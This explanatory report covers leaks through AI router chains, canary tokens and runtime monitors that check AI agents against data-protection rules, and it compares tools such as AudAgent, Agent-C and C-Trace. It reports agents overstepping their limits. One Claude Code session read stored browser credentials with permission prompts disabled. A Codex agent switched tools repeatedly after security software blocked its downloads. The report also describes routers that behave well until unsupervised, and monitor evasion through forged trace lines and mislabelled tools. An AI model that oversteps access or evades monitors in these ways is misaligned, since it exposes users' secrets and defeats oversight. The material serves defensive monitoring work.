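A prompt often passes through several companies. A service called a router may forward it to whichever provider is cheapest, sometimes through resellers, and each company on the way can read it. UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains* reports that Moore looked for the source of leaks by sending requests to the same model through different resellers. The requests were identical except for the secrets in them, so if someone later used a secret, Moore could tell which route it had taken. Dragos also sent slightly faulty requests, because the error messages revealed which companies had handled them. Dragos traced about 2,000 routes, and several hundred included a system that it could not identify.

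In the largest of the three breaches, attackers stole a couple of hundred AWS keys during a few short periods in late October. They tried some within hours, searched the accounts for files and passwords, and attempted to create their own logins. Some of the keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran. Moore infers that the attackers were copying requests as they arrived. If he is right, no retention setting could have protected those requests, because the attackers copied them before the provider had stored anything it could delete.

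Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* reports that other leaks required no break-in, because several resellers could log the prompts.

Three providers have since published explanations. According to ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves*, Together AI said that a coding agent had exposed a repository credential on GitHub, which allowed an outsider to download stored prompts. Phala reported a compromised server, and Novita said that a configuration error had sent some requests to another company, MiniMax. ENTER.CO says these are the three providers that the router OpenRouter removed after the experiment, but Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* says that neither OpenRouter nor Dragos has named the removed providers. Either way, Together AI's account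 shows how one credential exposed by an agent can expose many other people's prompts, along with any passwords in them.

### Interpreting a triggered canary

A triggered canary shows that someone or something read the text, but it may not show why. Dragos found that an unnamed Chinese AI lab had opened the secret web addresses in more than half of the prompts sent to its models. Hackaday reports that the Chinese company MiniMax says that an automated security system logged and opened addresses from forwarded prompts, and that the company has switched this off. Such systems do open links to check for malicious software, but it is hard to think of an innocent reason for logging in with a password from somebody else's prompt.

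In one case, someone posted a prompt's secret address in a chat on the workplace app Feishu 24 days after Dragos sent the prompt, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened the address within two minutes. KBY Technologies explains that Dragos had told the provider only the first eight characters of the address. The person who posted it must therefore have had access to a stored copy of the full address.

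The retailer could plant canaries in its own data stores, such as a fake customer with a unique email address in `customers`. The support agent's statement would copy that row too if the fake customer had requested a refund. The retailer would get an alert only if somebody emailed the address, not when the row was copied. But it could also scan its files and tables for the address, which is simpler than searching for 4,000 real customers.

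A fake key, or canary, in a configuration file could reveal an agent that uses credentials it doesn't need, but it triggers no alert if the agent only reads the key and copies it elsewhere. Canaries are therefore better at detecting the consequences of insecure storage than the insecure storage itself.

### What a silent canary does not prove

Thieves sometimes use stolen credentials almost immediately. The security blog ai.rud.is (2026) describes a machine in Tokyo that stole temporary AWS keys from a decoy and tried them ten seconds after they were created. But the Feishu address took 24 days to surface, and an organisation that had stopped watching after two weeks would have missed it. A canary that has triggered no alert in that time may still have been stolen.

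An attacker may also behave well at first. VPN Central's *AI router flaws let attackers inject malicious code and steal sensitive data* describes a separate study in which 17 free routers accessed AWS accounts with the researchers' canary keys. Some routers misbehaved only when an agent was working without supervision, and some only after 50 requests, so a test of 50 prompts would have found nothing wrong.

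Planting more canaries helps if a thief tries only some of the keys they steal. If the thief tries one key in ten at random, a single canary has a 90% chance of triggering no alert, but the chance that none of 20 canaries triggers one is about 12% (0.9²⁰). This assumes that the thief can't tell canaries from real keys. If all 20 belong to accounts that look empty, the thief may learn to avoid them, and the extra canaries add very little.

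The absence of an alert is least informative for personal data, because someone can read a customer's complaint, use it to train a model or add it to a marketing profile without ever contacting her. A fake customer in the same table would receive no email, and the retailer would have no sign that anyone had read the table. The alarm may also have failed, for example because the fake customer's mailbox no longer accepts messages. The retailer can rule that out fairly easily by writing to the address from time to time and checking that the alert arrives.

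## Writing rules that a monitor can check

Suppose the retailer's data policy is to "keep customer data no longer than needed". A program can't check a trace against that policy until someone has decided which data it covers, what counts as keeping it, when the retention period starts and how long it lasts. The retailer might decide that the period starts when an agent copies rows from `customers` into another store, and that it lasts 30 days. The monitor can then check whether each log entry that records a copy is followed within 30 days by an entry that records that copy's deletion.

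This test can give a different result from the original sentence. The manager needed the support agent's table for one afternoon, so the sentence requires the retailer to delete it that day, but the test allows a month. A copy for an audit that takes six weeks would fail the test even though the auditors still need it. Whoever translates a policy into rules has to make choices like the one-month limit, and so decides part of the policy.

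### Allow and deny rules

The simplest rules allow or deny each tool call on its own, based on the tool, the type of data and the destination. The retailer might start with the rules below, apply the first one that matches a call, and deny any call that matches none.

| Tool | Type of data | Destination | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | Credential | Anywhere except the secrets manager | Deny |
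| Web search | Personal data | Any | Deny |
| Database | Personal data | The retailer's own database | Allow |
| Any | Neither | Any | Allow |

The first row would stop the support agent from saving the database password if the recogniser finds the password in the call. The third row would allow the agent to copy the 4,000 customer rows, because they stay in the retailer's database. The retailer could prohibit all new tables, but then the agent couldn't make harmless ones either.

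Some calls are acceptable only if something else happened first. An agent may send a marketing email only if the customer has agreed to marketing, but the call looks the same whether or not she has agreed. An agent may read out an order's details only after it has checked who is asking.

Kahani, Barati and Addae (2026), in *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents*, tested how well single-call filters handle such cases. They tried to talk four agents, for a shop, an airline, a clinic and a bank, into breaking data protection rules. One filter used Presidio, Microsoft's open-source tool for detecting personal data, to block messages and tool calls containing highly sensitive data such as card numbers. Without a filter, the shop's agent sent marketing without consent in every attack dialogue. With the Presidio filter, it still did so in 98% of them. The filter was much better at stopping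 the agent from collecting unnecessary data, which is visible in the call itself. It cut the success rate of those attacks from 80% to 24% on one set of prompts and from 100% to 6% on another.

A cruder filter blocked every tool call that contained certain kinds of data, such as dates of birth and government ID numbers. It stopped all the over-collection attacks, but interfered with 98% of ordinary conversations with the bank's agent, which needs those details to check customers' identities.

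### Two rules about earlier and later events

CaMeLoT checks plans using temporal logic, which can express rules that depend on other events. Metric first-order temporal logic adds time limits and lets a rule refer to particular items, such as one store or one customer.

Take the rule that an agent may write personal data only to a store that someone has registered beforehand:

□ ∀s (write(s) → ◆ register(s))

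Here □ means "at every point in the trace", ∀s means "for every store s", and ◆ means "at some earlier point". Under this formula, an agent may write personal data to a store only if that store was registered earlier in the trace.

To apply the rule, a monitor keeps a list of registered stores. When the support agent tries to create `refund_work`, the monitor looks for that name, doesn't find it and blocks the statement. The rule depends only on past events, so the monitor can check it before the write happens. If the monitor had only recorded the write, it would still have been a violation even if someone had registered the table five minutes later.

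This version has a gap, because it accepts a store whose registration someone has since withdrawn. The operator S, for "since", closes it:

□ ∀s (write(s) → (¬withdraw(s) S register(s)))

The part in brackets means that someone registered the store and nobody has withdrawn the registration since.

The second rule is that someone must delete every copy within 30 days:

□ ∀c (copy(c) → ◇[≤30 days] delete(c))

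The symbol ◇ means "at some later point", here within 30 days. Suppose the agent creates its table at 14:02 on 1 March. If someone deletes the table on 20 March, the retailer has complied with the rule. If nobody does, the monitor can't report a violation until 14:02 on 31 March, because until then someone could still delete the table in time. The monitor also had nothing to block on 1 March, since creating the table didn't break this rule.

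In practice, a monitor can run the rule backwards by searching regularly for overdue copies:

overdue(c) = ¬delete(c) S[>30 days] copy(c)

This finds any copy that an agent made more than 30 days ago and nobody has deleted. The monitor has to track every undeleted copy and keep running long after the session that made it has ended. It could also send a reminder on day 25, which is more useful to the retailer than an alert on day 31.

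The retailer can partly enforce the second rule by blocking violations before they happen. If it requires an agent to schedule a working table's deletion before creating the table, the monitor can block any statement that would create a table without a scheduled deletion. The deletion could still fail, so the retailer would also need the 30-day check, but that check would find far fewer forgotten tables.

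Another weakness is that each copy gets a new deadline. An agent could keep the customers' details indefinitely without breaking the rule by copying `refund_work` into a new table every 29 days and deleting the old one. Lineage can prevent this if each copy of a working table inherits the original's deadline.

### Translating a privacy policy with AudAgent

Most organisations already have a privacy policy in ordinary language. *AUDAGENT* (Zheng, Chen and Hu, 2025) presents a tool that translates such a policy into a checkable form and compares an agent's behaviour with it. AudAgent runs on the user's computer and reads the traffic between the agent's software, the model and outside tools. It can display violations in a web browser or block them. Users can also add their own rules in plain English.

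AudAgent represents a policy as a set of five-part entries. It describes each piece of personal data in the trace in the same way so that it can compare the data with the policy.

| Part | Possible values in the policy | How AudAgent determines it from the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Type of data | For example, email address | Presidio recognises it |
| Collection | Direct or indirect | Direct if the user supplied it, indirect if it came through a tool |
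| Purpose | Relevant or irrelevant | Relevant if the data appears again later in the task |
| Disclosure | Permitted recipients | The name of the tool that receives it |
| Retention | A length of time | The time from collection to the latest reappearance |

For example, an entry might allow an agent to collect an email address directly, use it for relevant purposes, disclose it to Google Workspace and keep it for 30 days.

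To produce these entries, AudAgent gives the policy to several language models and keeps only those that enough of them agree on. Suppose that M models judge independently whether an entry belongs in the policy, each is right with probability α, and m of them vote for it. If the entry was equally likely to be right or wrong before the vote, the probability that it is right is:

P = 1 / (1 + ((1 − α)/α)^(2m − M))

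If four models are each right 80% of the time, a correct entry gets exactly three votes with probability 4 × 0.8³ × 0.2 = 0.4096. An incorrect entry gets exactly three with probability 4 × 0.2³ × 0.8 = 0.0256. The first probability is 16 times the second, so an entry with three votes out of four has a 16/17, or about 94%, chance of being correct.

The calculation depends on the models making independent mistakes, which Zheng and colleagues acknowledge is an idealisation. If all four misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way, their agreement is no stronger evidence than one model's opinion.

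Voting can also discard a correct entry. The researchers had versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek translate the four companies' privacy policies from November 2025, and required three votes to keep an entry. Only DeepSeek's translation included temporary chats, which OpenAI's policy mentions as a separate type of data in its section on retention, so that entry was lost. The researchers also estimated each model's accuracy at between 0.82 and 0.98, but they treated the vote result as the right answer, so these figures measure agreement more than accuracy.

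AudAgent then has to match the policy's words to the data it finds. A policy may mention "contact information" while Presidio detects an email address. AudAgent uses an ontology, a graph of broader and narrower terms, to establish that an email address is a kind of contact information. A second graph does the same for recipients, so a policy allowing disclosure to "search providers" covers Google. The terms come partly from the policy and partly from outside sources, including California's consumer privacy law.

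AudAgent checks each type of data with a finite automaton, a simple machine that is always in one of a few states and moves between them when particular events occur. In the email example, the automaton moves to "collected" when the user supplies the address, to "processed" when the agent uses it for the task, and to "disclosed" when the agent sends it to Google Workspace. A timer checks the 30-day limit at each move. If the agent sends the address to a service that the policy doesn't mention, the automaton has no move for that event, and AudAgent reports a violation. It also reports any type of personal data that the policy doesn't cover.

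### Testing AudAgent

The researchers tested whether agents would refuse to handle a US Social Security number. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5 (the version of 29 September 2025), GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. The paper gives no date for the test, but all four models are now at least a year old. When the user asked each agent to search the web for the number, all four refused. The user then asked each agent to save the number to some notes. The file-saving tool was really a web search under a false name, so using it would send the number out.

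Only GPT-4o refused the second request. DeepSeek warned about the risk and asked for confirmation, while Claude and Gemini went ahead. This is weak evidence that the models are careless, because saving a user's own number at the user's request is reasonable and they had no indication that the tool's description was false. It is better evidence that a model can't protect data from a tool with a false description, so something outside the model has to check where the data goes.

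AudAgent blocked the Social Security number with a built-in rule that prohibits agents from collecting or disclosing such numbers. This is an ordinary deny rule, which needs neither the voting nor the automaton. It would also stop a payroll agent from doing legitimate work.

AudAgent can check only the personal data that its recogniser finds. On 100 prompts from a public test suite, the recogniser had a precision of 0.86 and a recall of 0.75 (an F1 score of 0.80). On 100 samples from a harder dataset, it had a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.52 (an F1 score of 0.57), so nearly half of the personal data never reached the automaton. The paper proves that AudAgent reports compliance only when an agent has complied, but the proof assumes that the recogniser finds all the sensitive data.

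AudAgent adds little delay. In the paper's timing table, it slows one search task by 0.12 seconds with Gemini, 0.23 with GPT-4o and 0.51 with Claude, or 6% to 13% of the task's time. The paper's text gives the range as 0.29 to 0.51 seconds, which doesn't match the table. Starting AudAgent takes another 3.7 seconds. There is no result for DeepSeek because it couldn't use the search tool.

### Copies that never reappear

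AudAgent's retention check can't find a forgotten copy. It measures how long data keeps appearing in the trace, which can be very different from how long a store keeps it. In the paper's example, an agent takes an email address from a prompt and sends a welcome message through Gmail within three seconds. AudAgent records a retention period of three seconds, although the address probably remains in the sender's mailbox for years.

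If the support agent writes the database password to a file and the password never appears in the trace again, the recorded period ends when the agent writes the file. The 4,000 copied rows never enter the trace, so AudAgent cannot record a period for them.

AudAgent saves its timers between tasks, so it could in principle report data that reappears after 40 days. But it resets the timer whenever the agent collects the data again, and reading the data from a file through a tool may count as collecting it. The retailer would have to use the database's audit log or scan its data stores to enforce the 30-day rule.

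The test of purpose has a similar flaw, because AudAgent labels data "relevant" if it appears again later in the task. If the support agent read a customer's address and then added it to a marketing list, AudAgent would label the address relevant.

### Checking a tool call before it runs

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, describe Agent-C, which checks each proposed tool call against rules about order. A developer could write the registration rule like this:

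```
Before(write_table(store = s1), True,
       register_store(store = s2), s1 == s2)
```

"True" means the rule applies to every call of `write_table`, and the last condition means the two store names must match. If someone registered the store last month, that event won't be in the session's trace, so the developer can instead have Agent-C look up the store in the retailer's register when the agent makes the call.

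Agent-C translates the rules and the trace into logical formulas and adds the proposed call to the trace. It then uses a solver, a program that determines whether a set of formulas can all be true, to check whether the rules could still be satisfied. If they couldn't, Agent-C discards the call and has the model try again. It can go back to an earlier point in an open-weight model's output, but it has to resend the whole prompt to a commercial model that doesn't provide next-word probabilities.

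An "After" rule can require an agent that creates a table to delete it later. If the model tries to finish without deleting the table, Agent-C ends the session with an error, but the table remains. Agent-C can't express a 30-day limit on keeping the table, because its trace records the order of steps but not when they happened. For a working table, a rule that requires deletion before the session ends may be better than a 30-day limit.

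The researchers tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer service tasks, 115 for retail and 50 for an airline. In each setting, they added 17 hostile tasks in which the customer asks for something the policy forbids. They gave all the models the policy in words and compared them with and without Agent-C's checks.

Without the checks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the rules in 93% of the ordinary retail tasks but only 24% of the hostile ones, and it completed the harmful request in 29%. With the checks, every model followed the rules in every task and completed no harmful request. Sonnet also completed 80% of the ordinary retail tasks correctly, up from 77%. The open-weight model Qwen3-32B improved from 26% to 53%, apparently because blocking a forbidden step gave it another chance to find a permitted one, but its tasks took 44% longer on average.

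The perfect score shows that Agent-C enforces the rules its developers wrote, as its design guarantees, but not that those rules cover everything in the policy. The guarantee also holds only if no other program changes the data between the check and the call, which won't always be the case in a busy shop database.

Writing rules in this form takes skill, so the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to translate the retail policy. An agent using the translated rules scored the same as one using rules the researchers wrote. This is encouraging, but the policy was unusually precise. For example, it required refunds to go to the original payment method or an existing gift card. A phrase like "no longer than needed" gives a model far less detail to translate.

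### Data protection rules as tests

Kahani and colleagues built a monitor, C-Trace, to replace the single-call filters. It labels each event with the kinds of data it contains and the purposes it serves, then applies four rules based on the GDPR. In the table, e is an event, C(e) is the set of kinds of data in it, and N(π) is the set of kinds of data that purpose π requires.

| Rule | Test | In words |
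|---|---|---|
| Consent | use(π) → ◆ consent(π) | Someone must have consented to the purpose earlier |
| Purpose limitation | purposes(e) ⊆ declared purposes | The organisation must have declared the purpose |
| Data minimisation | C(e) ⊆ N(π₁) ∪ N(π₂) ∪ … | At least one of the call's purposes must require each kind of data |
| Erasure | mention(s) → ¬◆ erase(s) | No event may disclose a person's details after their erasure |

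The consent rule doesn't apply to purposes that the organisation may lawfully pursue without consent, such as support. Where the rule does apply, an agent can't satisfy it by accepting a customer's word. C-Trace ignores a message like "I already consented yesterday" because only the application's own consent form can create a consent event.

None of the four rules sets a deadline for deletion, although Kahani and colleagues also wrote the rules in a temporal logic that could express one. They checked this version and another against the main program on hundreds of traces, and the results agreed every time. This check guards against programming errors, but all three versions could still be based on the same misreading of the law.

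The test used GPT-4o mini, set up to carry out requests without refusing, so that only the monitor could stop a violation. Each of the four agents was tested on 400 attack dialogues and 100 harmless ones. With perfect labels, C-Trace stopped every violation and blocked nothing harmless, a result the researchers say "is not a real-world deployment guarantee".

They then removed labels at random to imitate a recogniser that misses data. With 10% of the labels missing, up to 12% of the attacks that had worked without a monitor succeeded, depending on the agent and the type of attack. This maximum rose to 33% with 25% of the labels missing and 60% with half missing. The researchers call 10% realistic, but Presidio missed 25% and 48% of the personal data in AudAgent's two tests. The studies measured different things, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but an organisation that relies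 on a standard recogniser should probably expect results closer to the worse end of this range.

Errors in the other direction cause false alarms. When the researchers added wrong labels at a rate of 10%, C-Trace blocked something in up to 16% of harmless dialogues. Applying the rules typically takes about two millionths of a second per event, so an organisation would gain more from improving its recogniser than from making the rules faster.

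### Replaying recorded attacks

AudAgent, Agent-C and C-Trace all ran alongside live agents. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) instead applied temporal rules to recordings that other researchers had published, using MonPoly, an existing monitor for metric first-order temporal logic.

Five general rules each required approval for one kind of risky action: destroying data, disabling protection, paying money, sending data out or changing a device's settings. The rules caught 347 of 483 attacks (71.8%) in a collection called STAC and 1,354 of the 1,931 successful attacks (70.1%) on GPT-4o in AgentDojo. They also raised an alert on 36 of 123 harmless AgentDojo runs (29.3%).

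We can learn little about temporal logic from these results, because the AgentDojo recordings contain no approvals. A rule that requires approval before a payment therefore raises an alert at every payment, and a list of risky words would work just as well. In the banking tasks, the rules caught 97.4% of the successful attacks but also raised an alert on 79.2% of the harmless runs, since payments are an ordinary part of banking. The recordings also contain no times, so nobody could use them to test a 30-day limit.

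The researchers identified actions and approvals by words in the tools' names, which caused mistakes. At first, the software treated "ack", short for "acknowledge", as a sign of approval, but those letters also appear in the names of tools for the chat service Slack. This and a similar error reduced detection in AgentDojo from 70.1% to 61.6%. In one STAC attack, the agent called a tool named `confirm_for_deletion` and then deleted the data. The rule accepted the first call as approval, although the name alone doesn't show that a person had confirmed the deletion.

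An attacker may also be able to forge the history that a rule depends on. Kekatos and colleagues wrote rules that considered where a value came from. A single line planted in the trace defeated a simple version of the check in 94% to 99% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Tying the value to the particular lookup that produced it prevented this. The registration rule needs the same precaution. The event `register(s)` should come from the retailer's own register, because a hostile complaint could easily contain the words "this store is registered".

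The table below compares how the four approaches would handle the retailer's two rules.

| Approach | Write only to a registered store | Delete every copy within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| AudAgent | Its five parts don't include a store | Detects a breach only if the data reappears |
| Agent-C | Can block the write | Can require deletion before the session ends, but has no clock |
| C-Trace | Would need a fifth rule, which could block the write | Would need a new rule and a monitor that runs after the session |
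| MonPoly | Can detect the write, or block it if connected to the agent | Can detect the breach if the log has timestamps and records deletions |

The retailer could sensibly combine a check before each write with a separate daily search for copies that are overdue for deletion. The check has to be fast and run wherever the agent works, while the search needs a complete record of copies and deletions.

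### Vague policies

OpenAI's privacy policy says that the company keeps personal data "for only as long as we need" to provide its services or for other legitimate purposes. When Zheng and colleagues translated the February 2026 version with ChatGPT-5.2, AudAgent turned this into an unlimited retention period, a rule that no agent could break. The translation also left out the policy's specific limits, including 30 days for temporary chats.

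Treating the period as unlimited is defensible when software needs a number and doesn't have one, but it is dangerous because the monitor will report compliance. It would be safer to mark the rule as undecided and ask a person to supply a limit. Zheng and colleagues recommend something similar when the models' readings of a policy differ. Here, though, the models could all give the same reading, that the policy contains no number, so matching readings don't show that a rule is complete.

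Sometimes an event is a better limit than a number of days. The support agent's table exists to produce a summary, so the retailer could require its deletion within a day of the manager receiving it:

□ ∀c (deliver(c) → ◇[≤1 day] delete(c))

Here deliver(c) means that the manager has received the work for which the agent made copy c. This rule comes much closer to "no longer than needed" than 30 days does, and the extra day leaves time for a follow-up question. But if the agent fails and never delivers a summary, the extra day never begins, so the retailer would keep the 30-day rule as a fallback.

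### Who decides the purpose

A monitor can't observe a purpose directly, so C-Trace mostly relies on a table in which the developer assigns each tool a purpose. Looking up a customer counts as support, for example, and sending a marketing email counts as marketing. C-Trace also adds any other purpose the user mentions in the request. This works for tools that do one job, but the support agent's database tool could serve refunds, marketing or fraud checks with almost the same SQL statement, and the tool's name wouldn't show which.

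The retailer could attach a purpose to the session when the manager makes the request, have the monitor apply it to every later call, and require a person's approval before the agent can change it. Asking the agent to state its purpose wouldn't solve the problem, because an agent acting on hostile text could give any purpose the rules allow, and one taking a shortcut might sincerely describe anything it does as support. Some requests serve more than one purpose, and a manager in a hurry may pick the wrong one from a list, but the record would show who chose it.

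Someone also has to decide what each purpose requires. In C-Trace's example policy for the shop, support requires an email address and an order number. If an agent needed a phone number to arrange a collection, the monitor would treat it as unnecessary until someone added it to the policy. The rule covers only the kinds of data, not the number of people, so an agent that copied the email addresses and order numbers of all 4,000 customers would pass, even if only 300 had complained. The retailer would need another rule that compares the rows copied with the rows the task requires.

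Even with a complete trace, readers can disagree about what the law requires. To check their results, Kahani and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini the relevant GDPR articles and asked it to judge 251 violations that their test had identified. It agreed in 99% of the data minimisation cases but only 71% of the consent cases, because it was unclear when using a support channel for another purpose requires new consent. The model's judgment has no legal authority, but a privacy lawyer might hesitate over the same cases. The retailer should settle such questions before writing the rule and record its reasons, so that a reviewer who later disagrees with an alert can tell whether the agent or the rule was at fault.

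## Unusual behaviour and false alarms

Rules cover only what somebody thought of in advance. The retailer might have no rule about search indexes, for example. If the support agent copied customers' complaints into a new one, a monitor could still detect that the agent had never created a search index before. It does this by comparing each session with a baseline, a statistical description of how the agent normally behaves.

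### Scoring a session

The monitor first turns a session into numbers. For stored data, useful ones are the tables an agent reads, the customer rows it reads or copies, the new stores it creates and the credential files it opens. It then measures how far each number is from the usual one. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (2026), which scores the activity of employees, uses this formula:

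B = |x − μ| / (σ + ε)

Here x is the latest count, μ is the person's moving average, σ is the standard deviation (a measure of how much the count normally varies), and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The table applies the formula to the refund summary, using invented averages and standard deviations.

| Count per session | Average | Standard deviation | Refund summary | Score |
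|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tables read | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Customer rows read or copied | 300 | 80 | 4,000 | 46 |
| New stores created | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2 | 4.5 |
| Credential files opened or written | 0 | 0 | 1 | Depends on ε |

The copied rows stand out, and so do the new table and the password file if the monitor counts them as new stores. In the last row, the agent has never touched a credential file before, so the score depends mostly on the arbitrary choice of ε. It is 100 with ε = 0.01 and 10 with ε = 0.1. A simpler rule is to raise an alert the first time the agent touches a credential file.

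The framework caps the score at 6 so that an isolated spike can't dominate. With these figures, a session that copied 780 rows would score the same as one that copied 4,000. The difference matters for personal data, so the alert should include the raw count.

The moving average gives the latest count a weight of 8%. After the refund summary, the agent's average number of rows would rise from 300 to 0.08 × 4,000 + 0.92 × 300 = 596. After nine such sessions it would be about 2,250, and copying the whole customer list would look much closer to normal. The monitor should therefore leave a flagged session out of the baseline until someone has cleared it.

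Some sessions look unusual only when their counts are considered together. *Adaptive Monitoring and Real-World Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems* (2025) tests the Mahalanobis distance, a joint score that accounts for how counts usually vary together. For example, the number of rows an agent copies might normally rise with the number of complaints it summarises, with a correlation of 0.9. If a session's row count is 1.5 standard deviations above average and its complaint count is 1.5 below, neither is remarkable alone, but the joint score is 6.7. If both counts were 1.5 above average, the score would be only 1.5. This is a rough statistical version of the data minimisation test, because it flags an agent that copies more customer rows than its task would explain.

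A baseline can also describe the order of an agent's tool calls. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) learned the usual order from normal traces of two agents, one that directs patients to clinic departments and one that files purchase requests. A language model then summarised the conditions under which each short sequence makes sense. A trace that sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department follows a familiar order but breaks those conditions. With DeepSeek-V3, TraceAegis found 96% of the abnormal clinic traces, while the same model without a baseline found 78%. In a technology company's internal attack exercise, it found 132 of 140 planted changes to the sequence.

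These agents follow nearly the same steps every time, which makes them the easiest case for a baseline. The order of calls also shows little about how much data was copied. The support agent's session (look at the tables, copy some rows, query the copy) could have the same sequence as one that copied 30 customers' records.

*PrivacyPeek* (2026) suggests counts that track violations more directly, such as how often an agent opens a file unrelated to its task, fetches records from outside the relevant dates, or opens a file despite a confidentiality warning. The last is easy to count. For the other two, someone must first establish what the task needed, and the retailer could then write a rule instead.

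### Why an agent's normal behaviour keeps changing

Baselines of normal behaviour are hard to maintain even for human employees. *Rising From the Ashes* (2026) points out that each employee's normal behaviour shifts over time, and that analysts must keep adjusting the models but still get far more false alarms than they can review. *Fortifying the Agentic Web* (2025) argues that agents should be more predictable in some respects, because they work towards set objectives within set constraints. That is plausible for a clinic triage agent, but much less so for a coding agent, which may repair a web page and migrate a database on the same day.

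The same agent may also handle a request differently if the user rewords it or a developer edits the agent's standing instructions. The material the agent handles can change too. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran an email agent on an old mailbox from Enron, the energy company. The emails became more sensitive as the company headed for collapse, so a rising count of violations there is partly due to the emails themselves.

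To isolate the effect of memory, one study tested agents on fixed requests while varying how much they had stored. Violations caused by memory generally increased as the memory grew, even though nobody was attacking the agents. In one example, a developer's assistant writes itself a note on how to run a health check, then follows the note in a later session and exposes credentials. An agent's behaviour can therefore drift from its baseline without anyone updating anything.

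A new model is the most abrupt change. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) notes that a provider's update may change how tools behave or what their output looks like, so the organisation has to recalibrate. *Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes suspending the agent at once, replacing the baseline and reinstating the agent only after it passes validation. It rightly argues that comparing a new model with an old baseline can produce either many false alarms or unjustified confidence. But a retailer that suspended its support agent at every update would soon stop updating the model or start skipping validation.

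A cheaper precaution is to run saved tasks through both versions before switching. *RADE* (2026) measures the share of requests for which the outcome changes:

D = Pr[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)]

Here g gives the type of outcome for request x, such as answering, refusing or asking a person. If 40 of 500 saved refund requests end differently under the two versions, D is 8%, and those 40 are the ones to inspect. D doesn't measure how much data each version copies. If both versions create a working table, but the old one copies 300 rows and the new one 4,000, the type of outcome is the same, so the retailer should also compare the counts in the earlier table.

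When an agent works under an employee's login, it is harder to establish a baseline of normal behaviour for that account, as it is with a shared database account. *Uncovering the Top Risks of AI Agents and How to Mitigate Them*, an advisory from DTEX, which sells monitoring software, describes a desktop agent whose activity looked the same as its user's except at the start, when one program launched another.

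### A week of alerts at Sophos

Security software designed around the behaviour of people and intruders already raises alerts about the activity of AI agents. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* examines alerts from seven days in June 2026 on Windows machines running the company's endpoint protection. It covers alerts caused by programs that an agent had started, directly or indirectly. The agents included Claude Code, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex, according to The Hacker News (2026).

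Among the rules that block an action, those about access to credentials accounted for 56.2% of the alerts and those about running suspicious programs for 28.8%. Sophos counted machines, so a machine where an agent triggered the same kind of rule fifty times counts once. The figures don't show how often agents access credentials, because there is no count of machines where agents worked without an alert. Sophos gives no totals either, and based on the rounded percentages, the total could be as small as 73, with 41 for credentials.

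The most common credential rule blocks programs that use a Windows service to decrypt logins and other secrets saved in a browser. In the example Sophos examined, Claude Code was automating a browser with a skill from GStack, a popular skill collection. The skill started a chain of programs ending with PowerShell, the Windows command language, which decrypted the browser's protected data. Sophos considers this almost certainly benign, but thieves use the same technique to steal saved passwords.

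In another case, which is harder to excuse, Claude Code closed the user's browser, ran a Python script that read the browser's stored credentials, and listed the logins saved in Windows. The user had started Claude Code with permission prompts turned off.

In the Codex case, the agent tried to download the Python installer from the official website with `certutil`, a Windows certificate tool that intruders often misuse for downloads, and Sophos blocked it. The agent tried again a second later with a different destination, and then several more times. Ten minutes after its first attempt, it switched to `bitsadmin`, another built-in tool that intruders often misuse this way, and Sophos blocked that too. Coding agents now routinely change tools after a failure, which used to be good evidence of a human intruder because a simple malicious script would just fail.

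These alerts were false alarms, at least for GStack and Codex, if they are taken to mean that an intruder is on the machine. If an alert means only that a program is decrypting saved logins, it is correct, and the action is risky whoever started it. Sophos favours the second reading for several of its cases, though it has an interest in doing so because its own product raised the alerts. It accepts that some rules need adjusting for agents, and it has already narrowed one written more than five years ago.

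For stored credentials, the second reading is mostly right, because an innocent task can leave decrypted logins in a transcript. But an organisation that has approved GStack and still gets the same alert every day will learn to ignore the alert. The organisation has to decide whether to permit the action and, if it does, limit the exception to that skill and that exact chain of programs. Exempting everything Claude Code starts would also exempt the malicious skill that Datadog's researchers used to steal a GitHub token.

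The python.org download, by contrast, involved no sensitive data, so that alert is a false alarm for a monitor of data handling. Repeated attempts to get around a block would still be worth counting.

### Eighteen violations among 2,018 alerts

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms if violations are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the retailer's agents write to its stores 200,000 times a day and 20 of those writes are violations. The monitor has a recall of 90%, so it finds 18 of them. Its false-alarm rate is 1%, so it also flags about 2,000 of the 199,980 harmless writes. Only 18 of the roughly 2,018 alerts are real, a precision of 0.9%.

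In general, with n writes, v violations, recall r and false-alarm rate f:

precision = rv / (rv + f(n − v))

Improving the recall hardly helps, because a monitor that found all 20 violations would still raise 2,000 false alarms. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.01% leaves about 20 false alarms, so 18 of 38 alerts are real, or 47%. At five minutes per alert, review would take 168 hours a day at the original false-alarm rate and about three hours at the lower one.

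Tracing could plausibly achieve such a reduction. If provenance labels show that only 2,000 of the 200,000 writes contain customer data or credentials, the monitor can ignore the rest. A 1% false-alarm rate on those 2,000 gives the same 20 false alarms. This works only if the labels cover the violations. If they miss half, as they would if agents often copied rows inside the database without lineage being recorded, the monitor finds 9 violations among 29 alerts. That precision still looks respectable, but the alerts would not show that half the violations were unlabelled.

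Published tests can understate this problem because they contain so many violations. TraceAegis reached 97% precision on the clinic traces with DeepSeek-V3, but its figures imply that half the test traces were abnormal and that it flagged about 10 of 300 normal ones. At that rate, 200,000 harmless events would produce more than 6,000 false alarms. *Skynet* (2026), a detector trained only on normal workflows, reports high recall with a false-alarm rate below 1% on three public benchmarks. At this volume, that could still mean nearly 2,000 false alarms a day.

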